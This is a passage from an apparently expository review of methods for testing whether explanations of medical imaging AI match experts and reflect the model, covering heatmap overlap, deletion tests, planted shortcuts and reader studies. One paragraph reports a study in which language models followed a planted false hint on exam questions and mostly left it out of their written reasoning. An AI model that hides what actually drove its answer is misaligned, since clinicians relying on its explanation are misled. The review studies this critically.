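| 120 × 120 | 0.11 | 0.20 | Hit |
| 80 × 80 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Hit |
| 60 × 60 | 0.44 | 0.62 | Hit |
| 40 × 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Hit |
| 20 × 20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Hit |

The 80-pixel and 20-pixel squares get the same scores, although the first includes a lot of healthy tissue and the second misses three quarters of the lesion. A researcher who tried every threshold and reported the best score would also give a perfect score to a heatmap that looks like a large blur on the screen.

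Careful researchers therefore fix the rule for choosing a threshold in advance. Some use Otsu's method, which finds the threshold that best separates hot pixels from cool ones without using the expert's outline. Others choose the threshold that works best on a separate set of images. Others score the heatmap at every threshold and summarise the results in one number, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie in the expert's region, and recall is the share of the expert's region that the heatmap highlights.

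### Early tests on chest X-rays

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) used the precision-recall measure to test eight heatmap methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. Experts had traced each pneumothorax in one collection and drawn boxes around pneumonia in the other.

They also scored two alternatives to heatmaps. One was a network trained on the experts' marks to find the disease. The other was the average of all the marks in the training and validation images, which they applied unchanged to every patient. This average shows where the disease usually is but contains no information about the individual patient.

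| Area under the precision-recall curve | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the experts' marks, the same for everyone | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, a method that builds its heatmap from whole regions of the image, beat the average mark in both collections. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM and two other methods did about as well as the average mark, and the remaining four did significantly worse. XRAI's score varied widely from one pneumothorax to the next, with a standard deviation (0.240) larger than its mean.

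The pneumonia column also shows why a score means little without a baseline. A map that ignores the patient can score 0.465, because pneumonia tends to occupy large areas in predictable parts of the lungs. Arun and colleagues mention that eye specialists in an earlier study rated one of the eight methods, guided backpropagation, highly. In their own tests, it did no better than the average mark.

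The 2022 study of CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' outlines, included a human benchmark. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference standard. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, and the study scored their outlines in the same way as seven heatmap methods.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76% lower. Heatmaps did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings. They also often merged separate patches of disease on an X-ray into one large area.

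Grad-CAM's coarse resolution explains much of this. ResNet50, a common network, reduces a 224-pixel-wide image to a 7 × 7 grid in the layer that Grad-CAM uses, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. If a nodule is 10 pixels across and the heatmap highlights only the correct cell, the IoU is still only about 0.1. A low overlap score for a small lesion may therefore reflect the coarse grid, and the hit rate is the fairer measure.

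Both studies used convolutional networks that are now old, and heatmap methods have changed since, but the results have improved less than one might hope. *MedicalPatchNet*, a paper from February 2026, presents a model that scores separate patches of an X-ray and combines the scores into a diagnosis, so the same scores also provide the heatmap. The model classified the CheXlocalize findings about as well as a conventional network (an area under the curve of 0.907 versus 0.908), but the radiologists remained substantially better at pointing to them.

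Heatmaps have also matched radiologists' markings poorly in mammography. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by Cerekci and colleagues in which the hottest pixel fell inside the radiologists' boxes in 41% of cases with Grad-CAM, 30% with Grad-CAM++ and 35% with Eigen-CAM. The figures were nearly the same among cancers that the model had correctly detected (41%, 31% and 36%), so wrong diagnoses can't explain the poor match.

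Another team used a method designed for the task and reported hit rates of 56% and 64% on different mammograms. These rates are higher but not directly comparable, because cancers may be larger and easier to point to in one collection than in another.

### Seven radiologists and a muscle disease

Most overlap studies report only the overlap score. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, also asked radiologists what they thought of the heatmaps. Distal myopathy is a group of genetic muscle diseases. The model classified MRI scans by whether they showed one of these diseases, with about 95% accuracy in cross-validation.

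Abbaspour Onari and colleagues had reference outlines, drawn by a senior radiologist, for only five of their 1,371 images. They scored the heatmaps with two measures that need no threshold. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total heat that falls inside the outline. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the hottest pixels that fall inside the outline, counting only as many pixels as the outline contains. The study's best heatmaps averaged 0.30 on the first measure and 0.39 on the second.

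Even these modest averages overstate how well most of the heatmaps did. On the first measure, one image scored 0.80 and the other four scored between 0.06 and 0.33. Without the best image, the average drops to 0.17.

Seven radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers with one to nine years of experience, then looked at the same five heatmaps. Their most common complaint was that the heatmaps highlighted too much. One called a heatmap "very broad and generic", and another wrote that there were "too many areas highlighted outside the region of interest". None agreed that the heatmaps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. In a few comments, though, radiologists called individual heatmaps "fairly useful" or "quite meaningful".

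At the end, five of the seven radiologists said they distrusted the model, and the other two said they tended to distrust it. Their ratings agree with the overlap scores, which is some evidence that overlap captures what radiologists dislike about a poor heatmap. But the radiologists chose between statements about the model, such as "I distrust the model", after judging its heatmaps. They may have been wrong to reject the diagnoses even if they were right about the heatmaps. Seven readers are also too few to show how radiologists in general would react.

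### How seldom researchers check the location

Formal comparisons of this kind are rare. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, reviewed 61 studies that explained AI output for dental X-rays, scans and photographs. In 56 of them, the researchers checked whether the explanation fell in an anatomically sensible place, usually just by looking at the images. Only six formally compared the explanation with marked regions. None tested faithfulness, and one measured clinicians' trust.

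The mammography literature is somewhat better, although none of the 14 studies in the review by Pesapane and colleagues was a reader study. Five offered only visual examples, seven measured some property of the explanations on their own data, and two tested the explanations on data from elsewhere.

Researchers who judge heatmaps only by eye usually choose which ones to publish, and any of the methods that Arun and colleagues tested can produce an attractive heatmap over an obvious tumour. Even a crude hit rate over all the images would be more informative. It would be easy to add when a collection already includes lesion outlines, as several public ones do.

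### Whose outline?

The case for scoring location assumes that experts agree on where the disease is, but the radiologists in the distal myopathy study often disagreed. They outlined the abnormal areas in the same five images, and Abbaspour Onari and colleagues scored the heatmaps against each person's outlines as well as the senior radiologist's. The heatmap that scored 0.80 against the senior radiologist's outline scored 0.84 against one of the seven and 0.02 and 0.00 against two others.

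Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also scored the seven radiologists' outlines against the senior radiologist's. On the rank measure, the heatmaps beat five of the seven, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model picks out the most important pixels better than most of the radiologists did. This comparison is unfair to the radiologists because every pixel inside a hand-drawn outline counts equally, so a small, careful outline will score badly. The first radiologist's marks lay 97% inside the senior radiologist's region but scored 0.25 on the rank measure, which suggests that they were in the right area but too small.

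Such differences can affect a good heatmap's score too. Suppose two radiologists outline the same lesion as a 40 × 40 pixel square, but one square is 10 pixels lower and 10 pixels further right. A heatmap that matches the first outline has an IoU of 1.00 with it and 0.39 with the second. If the researchers combine the outlines, the heatmap scores 0.70 against the area that either radiologist marked and 0.56 against the area that both marked. If a paper reports only one of these scores, readers can't tell how much it depends on the choice of reference area.

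Studies can sensibly handle disagreement between experts in two ways. They can keep the outlines separate, as *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* did by showing two radiologists' marks in different colours beside the AI's heatmap, or they can measure how well experts match each other and treat that as the upper limit, as the CheXlocalize researchers did. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than double that of the three benchmark radiologists. This is probably because consolidation has such vague edges that radiologists outline it differently, and a broad blur overlaps the reference outline better than a precise guess does. Grad-CAM is unlikely to be better than radiologists at locating consolidation.

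Boxes also add error, because a round lesion fills about 79% of the tightest box around it. Even a heatmap that matched the lesion perfectly would have an IoU of only about 0.79 against the box.

Some diseases and findings have no clear outline for experts to mark. The CheXlocalize researchers left out pneumonia because doctors diagnose it from the whole clinical picture, not from the X-ray alone, but the dataset Arun and colleagues used has boxes for it. In mammography, Pesapane and colleagues cite architectural distortion, in which tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern without a distinct mass, and subtle differences between the breasts that develop over time. An expert can draw a box around such a finding, but the box's edges are largely arbitrary.

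The limits of comparing heatmaps with marked regions are even clearer for models that predict future cancer, since there may be no lesion to mark yet. Pesapane and colleagues describe a study by Klanecek and colleagues in which a risk model's heatmaps changed with the time until diagnosis. When diagnosis was at most about a year away, the heatmaps concentrated on small areas, much as a detection system's would. When it was more than three years away, they reflected general characteristics of the breast, such as density. A heatmap spread over the whole breast would score badly against a box drawn around a lesion, but it might still accurately show the basis for a sound prediction.

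Evidence outside the lesion can be legitimate in ordinary diagnosis too. Radiologists compare one breast with the other and today's image with last year's, and a model that does something similar will use areas that no expert has outlined. But a model can also use outside evidence that it shouldn't, such as a chest drain when detecting pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues note that much of the drain lies outside the outlined pneumothorax. Overlap measures penalise a model equally for using either kind of evidence.

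### What a low or high score is evidence of

If the expert's outline is good, a low score can still have several causes. The heatmap method may have marked the wrong area even though the model used the lesion. The model may never have learned to recognise the disease, in which case the heatmap accurately shows that it relied on irrelevant parts of the image. Or both may work as intended, and the model may have used real evidence elsewhere in the image.

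A developer should replace the heatmap method if the first of these causes applies, retrain or discard the model if the second does, and perhaps change nothing if the third does.

The CheXlocalize results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, illustrate the difficulty. The model detected these devices very accurately, with an area under the curve of 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's hottest pixel fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. A model that accurate was evidently using something informative, so the second explanation is unlikely. But the model might have recognised the devices while Grad-CAM highlighted areas outside them, or it might have relied on other features of X-rays from very sick patients. The score can't distinguish these possibilities, and the CheXlocalize paper likewise concluded that it was hard to tell whether the model or the heatmap method was at fault.

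In the distal myopathy study, Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also blurred the areas that the heatmap marked as most important and, separately, those it marked as least important. On average, which they blurred first made almost no difference to the model's output. The heatmaps were probably a poor guide to what the model used, so the low overlap in this study seems to reflect a bad explanation more than a bad model.

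When a model's heatmap comes directly from the scores that produce its diagnosis, as in *MedicalPatchNet*, a developer can largely rule out the heatmap method as the cause of poor agreement with the expert's outline. The developer then has only the model's evidence and the outline to investigate, which makes the agreement measure considerably more useful.

Overlap scores also leave out the cases that matter most for over-reliance. If the model reports a pneumothorax in a healthy lung, there is no expert outline to compare with the heatmap. The CheXlocalize study based its main IoU results only on X-rays in which the model had correctly detected the finding, so that classification errors would not count against the heatmaps. This is reasonable for comparing heatmap methods, but a method can score very well even if nobody has examined its heatmaps on false alarms, where a radiologist would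 most need a warning.

A high score is good evidence that, on images like those tested, the heatmap falls where these experts see the disease. The evidence is stronger if the heatmap also scores higher than an average mark and still finds the disease when it occurs in an unusual place. A high score does not show that the model relied on the highlighted area. XRAI located disease best in Arun and colleagues' tests, but its heatmaps changed too little when the researchers replaced the model's learned weights with random ones.

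Sometimes an annotation only needs to show the right place. One that points to overlooked bleeding on a head CT scan is useful however the software reached its answer. For developers who want to show where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to mark it, since such networks beat every heatmap method in their tests. The mark then becomes part of the AI advice, and experimenters can score it as right or wrong like any other answer.

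## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Suppose that most of the arthritic knees in a set of training X-rays come from one hospital, which prints its initials in the corner of every film. A model trained on these films may learn to recognise the initials, much as other models learned to recognise chest drains. If it does, radiologists will prefer a heatmap that marks the joint, although only a heatmap that marks the initials shows how the model works.

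Clinicians' approval of a heatmap can't settle whether it is faithful to the model, however large the panel. To test that, researchers have to change the model or the image and see what happens, but few do. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, examined the records of 387 studies that used explainable AI. In 280 of them, the reviewers found an explanation but no evaluation of it. Ten had experts or readers assess the explanations, and four measured faithfulness or stability. The reviewers consulted full texts only when the records were unclear, so they may have missed some tests.

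### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that needs no clinicians. The researcher replaces a neural network's weights, which store everything it has learned, with random numbers and draws the heatmap again. If the heatmap looks the same, it cannot have depended on what the model learned.

Some popular explanation methods failed tests of whether they reflect the model. One was guided backpropagation, which tends to trace the edges in an image regardless of what the network has learned. Eye specialists had rated this method highly in a study mentioned by Arun and colleagues, so clinicians can like a display that has little to do with the model.

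The randomisation test can rule out an explanation method, but a method that passes may still highlight the wrong things. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained two models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. When they randomised each model's last layer, the new Grad-CAM heatmaps had almost no correlation with the originals (0.03 and −0.13), so Grad-CAM passed for both models.

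The heatmaps were still of little use for spotting errors. Between 47% and 66% of the reported abnormalities were false alarms, depending on the model and the site. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and how well that concentration separated correct findings from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For one model, a conventional convolutional network, the heatmaps scored 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi, while the model's own confidence scored 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69.

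For this network, the link between a sensible heatmap and a correct answer even reversed between hospitals. Among findings with similar confidence, those with heatmaps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the NIH, but tended to be correct more often in Hanoi. A radiologist who learned from one hospital's cases how far to trust such heatmaps would have learned the wrong rule for the other. Concentration on the chest is a crude stand-in for a radiologist's judgement, which would also consider whether the heatmap marked the right part of the chest.

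Chapagai and colleagues also point out that, for networks of a common design, a basic class activation map (the forerunner of Grad-CAM) is an exact rearrangement of the model's score for a finding. This makes the heatmap faithful to the model, but it also means the heatmap can't provide independent evidence that the score is right. Readers may therefore need more than a faithful explanation to catch a model's mistakes.

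### Deleting what the heatmap marks

Another test checks whether the highlighted pixels matter to the model. The researcher removes pixels one step at a time, starting with those the heat map ranks as most important, and records the model's output after each step. The area over the perturbation curve is the average fall in the output across the steps.

Suppose a model gives a tumour a probability of 0.95, and the researcher removes the whole image in four steps, starting with the pixels a heatmap ranks as most important. With one heatmap, the probability drops to 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, an average fall of 0.65 from the original. With another, it drops to 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10, an average fall of 0.35. Both end at 0.10 because the whole image is gone by then, but the first heatmap ranked the important pixels higher, so the probability fell sooner.

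The main weakness of deletion tests is that an image with holes in it is unlike the model's training images. The model's output may fall because the image looks strange, not because the missing pixels contained the evidence. Filling the holes with grey, black or a blur can give different results. The test can also miss real evidence. If a model uses both the hospital's initials and the joint to diagnose arthritis, and either is enough, deleting only the initials will not change the diagnosis.

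A more realistic approach is to edit the disease out of the image. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, and kept the cases that a model got right. They then used an image-editing model to remove the finding from the region that experts had marked, and kept only the cases where the answer flipped. Finally, they edited everything outside that region and kept the cases where the answer stayed the same. In the remaining cases, the region the experts had marked was also the region the model had used.

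None of the 11 existing explanation methods tested reliably found the experts' region. When the models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning, the best average overlap (IoU) by an existing method was 39%, 14% and 23% on three collections of X-rays. Even the 39% and 23% overstate how well the method behind them located the region. It captured practically all of the experts' region, but most of what it marked lay outside that region, so it had apparently drawn a box around almost the whole image.

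Xiong and colleagues had to discard every case in which a model relied on something the experts had not marked. Their collection therefore works well for testing whether a method can find legitimate evidence, but poorly for testing whether it would expose a shortcut.

### Pathologists' agreement and the deletion test

*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) scored the same explanation methods for both plausibility and faithfulness. Da Silva trained three networks to recognise cancer in small patches of microscope images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. Plausibility was measured by comparing the heatmaps with expert annotations on 2,847 patches, and faithfulness by a separate deletion test. The overlap figures below are for the most accurate network, and the deletion scores are averages over all three.

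| Method | Overlap with experts (IoU) | Average fall in output when marked pixels are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, averaged over three ways of dividing the image | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME with square tiles | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Grad-CAM++ heatmaps agreed best with the pathologists, but SHAP heatmaps tracked the model best, as measured by the deletion test. A hospital that chose its heatmap method by pathologists' agreement would therefore not have chosen the one that best tracked the model.

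The loss would have been small, though. SHAP moves from third place to first, and the other four methods keep the same order. Grad-CAM++ trails SHAP by only 0.04 on the deletion test, and the gap could partly reflect how the deletions damage the images. Removing the fine, scattered pixels that SHAP marks leaves speckles, which may disrupt the networks more than the hole left by removing the smooth areas that Grad-CAM++ marks.

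The size of the gap in overlap is also uncertain. da Silva reports no significant difference between Grad-CAM++ and SHAP (p = 0.12), but gives confidence intervals for the two that are far apart. With 2,847 patches, a difference of 0.06 should have been highly significant, so either the p-value or the intervals are probably wrong.

The two rankings are similar partly because the networks were very accurate and the overlap scores covered only tumours they had correctly detected. The rankings would probably have diverged for a network that relied on a stain or a scanner artefact. Clinicians' agreement is therefore a fair guide to faithfulness only when the model already uses the same evidence as clinicians, and developers often want an explanation because they don't know whether it does.

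da Silva argues that the networks probably did not rely on false cues, because the more accurate ones had heatmaps that overlapped better with the annotations. The correlation was strong (0.81 over 15 combinations of network and method), but it rests on only three networks. A network can also use both the tumour and a false cue, and overlap would then look respectable.

### Planting a false cue

Researchers can plant a shortcut in a model's training data so that they know what the model uses and can check an explanation against it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a paper on language-processing models, notes that earlier researchers had used human reasoning, the model's gradients and changes in its output in place of a known answer, and had reached conflicting recommendations.

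Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately introduced a flaw into models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays. They pasted a hospital tag, "MGH", onto the images of every child who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they added it to images from other age groups and counted how often the model switched to "before puberty". They used a model as a faulty example only if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as a sound one only if it switched less than 10% of the time.

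When the tag was present, the heatmaps for the faulty model highlighted it. They scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for visual similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, to an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. But heatmaps for the sound model, which ignored the tag, also scored between 0.46 and 0.61. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag and also the most likely to raise a false alarm. A radiologist who saw the tag highlighted could not have been sure that the model was using it.

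A heatmap can't reveal a model's reliance on the tag in films without the tag. The methods also failed when the planted cue was a blurred background, which has no outline to highlight. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that heatmaps can miss a model's sensitivity to colour or scale and cannot highlight something that is absent.

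Researchers can test such cues more easily by changing them. *From What to How* (2025) found signs that a skin-lesion model associated a red background with harmless lesions. After the researchers added red colouring to the images, the model's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. This shows that the model used redness, but the test was possible only because someone already suspected redness.

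Explanations that summarise many images may be better at exposing planted cues than a heatmap for one patient. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a model trained on chest X-rays after researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to cases of an enlarged heart. The text was clearly legible in the model's overall picture of an enlarged heart. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, heatmaps averaged over many brain images highlighted both the disease and the planted bias. These explanations would suit a developer auditing a model better than a radiologist reading one patient's image. In both studies, the researchers also knew what they were looking for.

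Planted cues are usually cruder than real ones. A tag that switches a model's answer 85% of the time is easy to detect, while a real model may rely slightly on a dozen features of a hospital's equipment. A method that misses a planted cue will probably miss subtler ones, but finding the planted cue is weak evidence that it would find them.

### Whether people notice the cue

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use explanations to recognise a faulty model. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, and asked how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only some participants that the model might rely on a false cue.

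Participants saw a SmoothGrad heatmap, a ranking of the training images that most influenced the model, scores for how much named concepts mattered to the model, or no explanation. The table shows their median recommendations.

| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
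| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation let unwarned participants conclusively reject the faulty model, and that only concept scores let warned participants do so. This is a fair reading, since a median rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. The heatmaps still had some value, because people who saw them rated the faulty model lower than the sound one. Without an explanation, unwarned people rated the two models alike and warned people preferred the faulty one.

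That amount of doubt might lead an engineer to investigate further, but it would be less useful to a radiologist with a patient waiting. The participants were not clinicians, and the task involved dog breeds rather than X-rays, but the result fits the study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from a biased model.

### Whether written rationales reflect what drove the answer

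Researchers test written rationales similarly, by removing or changing something and asking the model again. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to three 2025 models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model listed its reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out the words quoted for one step at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

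A good doctor might do no better on this test. One question describes a baby boy with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak–Higashi syndrome. A doctor who had used all four findings would probably give the same answer if the silver hair were left out. Removing one finding at a time therefore underestimates how much each contributed, and Afolabi and colleagues accept that their figure is a lower bound.

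The same objection applies to *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, which found that removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time across six models. The rate was 21.2% when the original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong. The paper takes this difference as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. It could equally mean that the models tended to be right when the question contained enough evidence that no single piece was essential.

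Random variation is also a problem. One of the six models, OpenBioLLM, gave its most common answer in only 73% of repeated runs on an unaltered question. Removing a concept changed its answer 28% of the time, about as often as we would expect with nothing removed, unless the removal test used settings that made answers vary less. Researchers should run the unaltered question as many times as the altered ones and subtract the rate at which its answer changes.

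The evidence from false hints is much stronger. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The hint clearly changed the answers, because the models had answered 86% to 92% of the same questions correctly without it. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. A physician who read only the explanation would have found medical reasons for an answer the model had taken from the hint.

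It may be reasonable for a model to accept an answer from a user who claims to know it, and newer models may be less easily influenced. But failing to mention the hint is harder to excuse. Similar hints occur in hospitals, for example when the doctor ordering a scan writes the suspected diagnosis on the request form.

Five physicians in the same study rated the models' replies to 30 questions from patients. They flagged invented facts in less than 1% of ratings for each model. The paper calls this part an assessment of faithfulness, but the physicians judged whether the replies were logical, accurate, complete, suitably urgent and safe, which are all qualities of the text and its medical content. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the general point that a checklist can be used to verify the content of a model's output but not why the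 model produced it.

When a model explains its answer about an image, a test should check whether it used the image at all. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist) replaced medical images with blank or shuffled ones and looked for models that kept the same answer and still described visual findings. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* gives the example of a model that reports a normal liver on a CT scan when the image is a chest X-ray. Training medical image models on text alone can raise their scores on medical questions while making them rely less on the image.

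Another approach is to edit a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes to match. *Position, Not Provenance* (Basu, 2026) did this by changing one detail, such as the side of the body or the severity of a finding, and feeding the edited reasoning back to the model. The results depended mainly on how the edited text was inserted and where it appeared in the input. A percentage for how "faithful" a model's reasoning is may therefore partly reflect the researcher's choice of method.

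Rationales may still help clinicians. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning may have helped the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment because they could check it against the scan, whether or not it had produced GPT-4's answers. But it would be a mistake to use a rationale to judge whether the model reasons soundly.

### Features named and scored by another model

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by looking inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of parts called features, in the hope that each corresponds to one idea, such as a chest tube. There are too many features to inspect by hand, so another AI model usually names them.

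Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to MAIRA-2, which drafts chest X-ray reports. GPT-4o named each feature from examples of text that did or did not activate it, without access to the X-rays. A language model then predicted from the name alone where the feature would be active. Of 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The researchers also turned features up or down to check whether this affected the reports, with mixed success.

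*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used images to test descriptions of model features. One copy of the model MedGemma described what a feature's images had in common, and another copy tried to pick that description out of five. The second copy chose correctly for 83 of 100 features from one imaging model and 70 of 100 from another, compared with 20 expected by chance. The test used only the features that scored best on a measure of clarity, and the scans showed only normal anatomy.

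Agreement between two copies of the same model is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a radiologist, because the copies may share the same misconceptions. Neither study tested whether radiologists would recognise the features from their names or diagnose better with them. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

### Building a known truth into a reader study

A reader study can test whether clinicians draw correct conclusions about a model, if the experimenters know the right answer beforehand. Experimenters can arrange this in at least three ways.

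Experimenters can plant a cue by training one model on films in which a hospital's marker is correlated with the disease, and another on films in which it is not. Each reader would see advice and explanations from one model and judge whether that model was fit for use. Both models are necessary because a reader who distrusts everything would look perceptive if every model were faulty. Most readers should not be warned about the marker, since in practice nobody will tell them which shortcut to look for.

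Researchers can also show readers deliberately mismatched explanations for some cases, such as a heatmap drawn after randomising the model's weights, or a rationale that the model wrote for a different answer. If readers rate these as highly as the real ones and follow the advice just as often, the content of the explanation makes no difference to them. For the test to be fair, the mismatch has to be subtle, because anyone would notice a heatmap outside the patient's body. Pesapane and colleagues may have created mismatches by accident when they altered the AI's recommendations for mammograms, and a study that did this deliberately would measure whether radiologists noticed.

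Finally, experimenters can ask readers to predict the AI's advice. After some cases with explanations, readers see a new film and say what they think the AI will advise, whatever their own diagnosis. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used this measure with AI models as the predictors. It reports that language models' explanations of their own answers help another model predict their behaviour, a more hopeful result than those from removing parts of a question. More reasoning effort made little difference. The predictors were not clinicians, who may use explanations differently.

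Clinicians can score well on the prediction task without understanding the model, so the task needs careful design. Suppose an AI system and a radiologist are each right about 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated. A radiologist who simply gives their own diagnosis will predict the AI's advice correctly in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A better test is to ask whether changing the image would change the advice. Experimenters could show the same knee X-ray with and without the hospital's initials, and ask whether the advice will differ. A radiologist who believes the model relies on the joint will say no, and will be wrong if it relies on the initials. For comparison, some readers should see the advice without the explanation.

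The same task could be used to test counterfactual images. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) offers "what-if" images to clinicians who want to understand how a model fails, and leaves to future work whether clinicians find them useful. If clinicians who had studied the images could predict the model's failures on new films better than those who had not, that would be much better evidence than usefulness ratings that the images had taught them something true about the model.

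## Eye tracking and studies in working clinics

Even a faithful explanation can't help a clinician who never looks at it. Ratings and diagnoses don't show whether readers looked, so some researchers also record what readers do between opening a case and answering it. A few have studied AI systems with explanations in hospitals, where clinicians have other patients waiting.

### Gaze, speech and time

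An eye tracker uses cameras aimed at the pupils to determine where someone is looking. Researchers count the fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot, in each part of the display. The record shows whether a reader looked at the explanation, for how long, and whether they did so before or after looking at the AI advice.

In a think-aloud protocol, readers say what they are thinking as they work. This can reveal their reasons, for instance that a radiologist discounted a heatmap because it had marked a rib. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) note in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that talking takes mental effort, can change how people approach the task, and leaves researchers with transcripts to interpret instead of numbers.

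Reading time is the easiest measure to collect, since software can log when a case opens and closes. It measures how much time an explanation adds, but ten extra seconds could mean careful checking or confusion.

Gaze is hard to interpret too. A radiologist can stare at a heatmap and disregard it, or be swayed by a single glance. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of the 76 dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They caution that eye tracking cannot measure why a person looked at something, and suggest combining it with think-aloud protocols or questionnaires.

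The equipment also affects fixation counts. Chanda and colleagues used ordinary webcams for 51 dermatologists and a dedicated eye tracker for the other 25. When dermatologists agreed with a diagnosis the AI gave without an explanation, the webcams recorded 8.2 fixations per image and the eye tracker recorded 19.4. Fixation counts are therefore useful for comparing conditions within a study, but not for comparing studies.

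### Where physicians look when they doubt the advice

Explanations could protect patients if doctors turned to them when the AI's advice looked wrong. In a simulated intensive care unit in London, Nagendran and colleagues tested whether doctors do this. Nineteen intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while they assessed a mannequin that stood in for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physician prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the physician confirmed or changed the prescription.

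The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The explanations covered how much better the recommended doses were than the alternatives, the predicted effect on the risk of death, the five most important pieces of patient data, and the three past cases that had most influenced the AI.

Physicians rejected the unsafe recommendations significantly more often than the safe ones. They also looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice (p = 0.002). But the average for an explanation rose only from 75 fixations (confidence interval 59 to 90) to 94 (77 to 111), and the intervals overlap. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect physicians from unsafe advice, and that nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation.

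That conclusion is a little too strong. The figures 75 and 94 seem to be averages for each of the four explanations. If so, the explanations together received about 76 of the 258 extra fixations. Fixations on them rose by about 25%, compared with about 45% for the rest of the screen. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge having too few physicians to detect a difference of this size, so the experiment shows only that physicians did not direct most of their extra attention to the explanations when the advice was dangerous.

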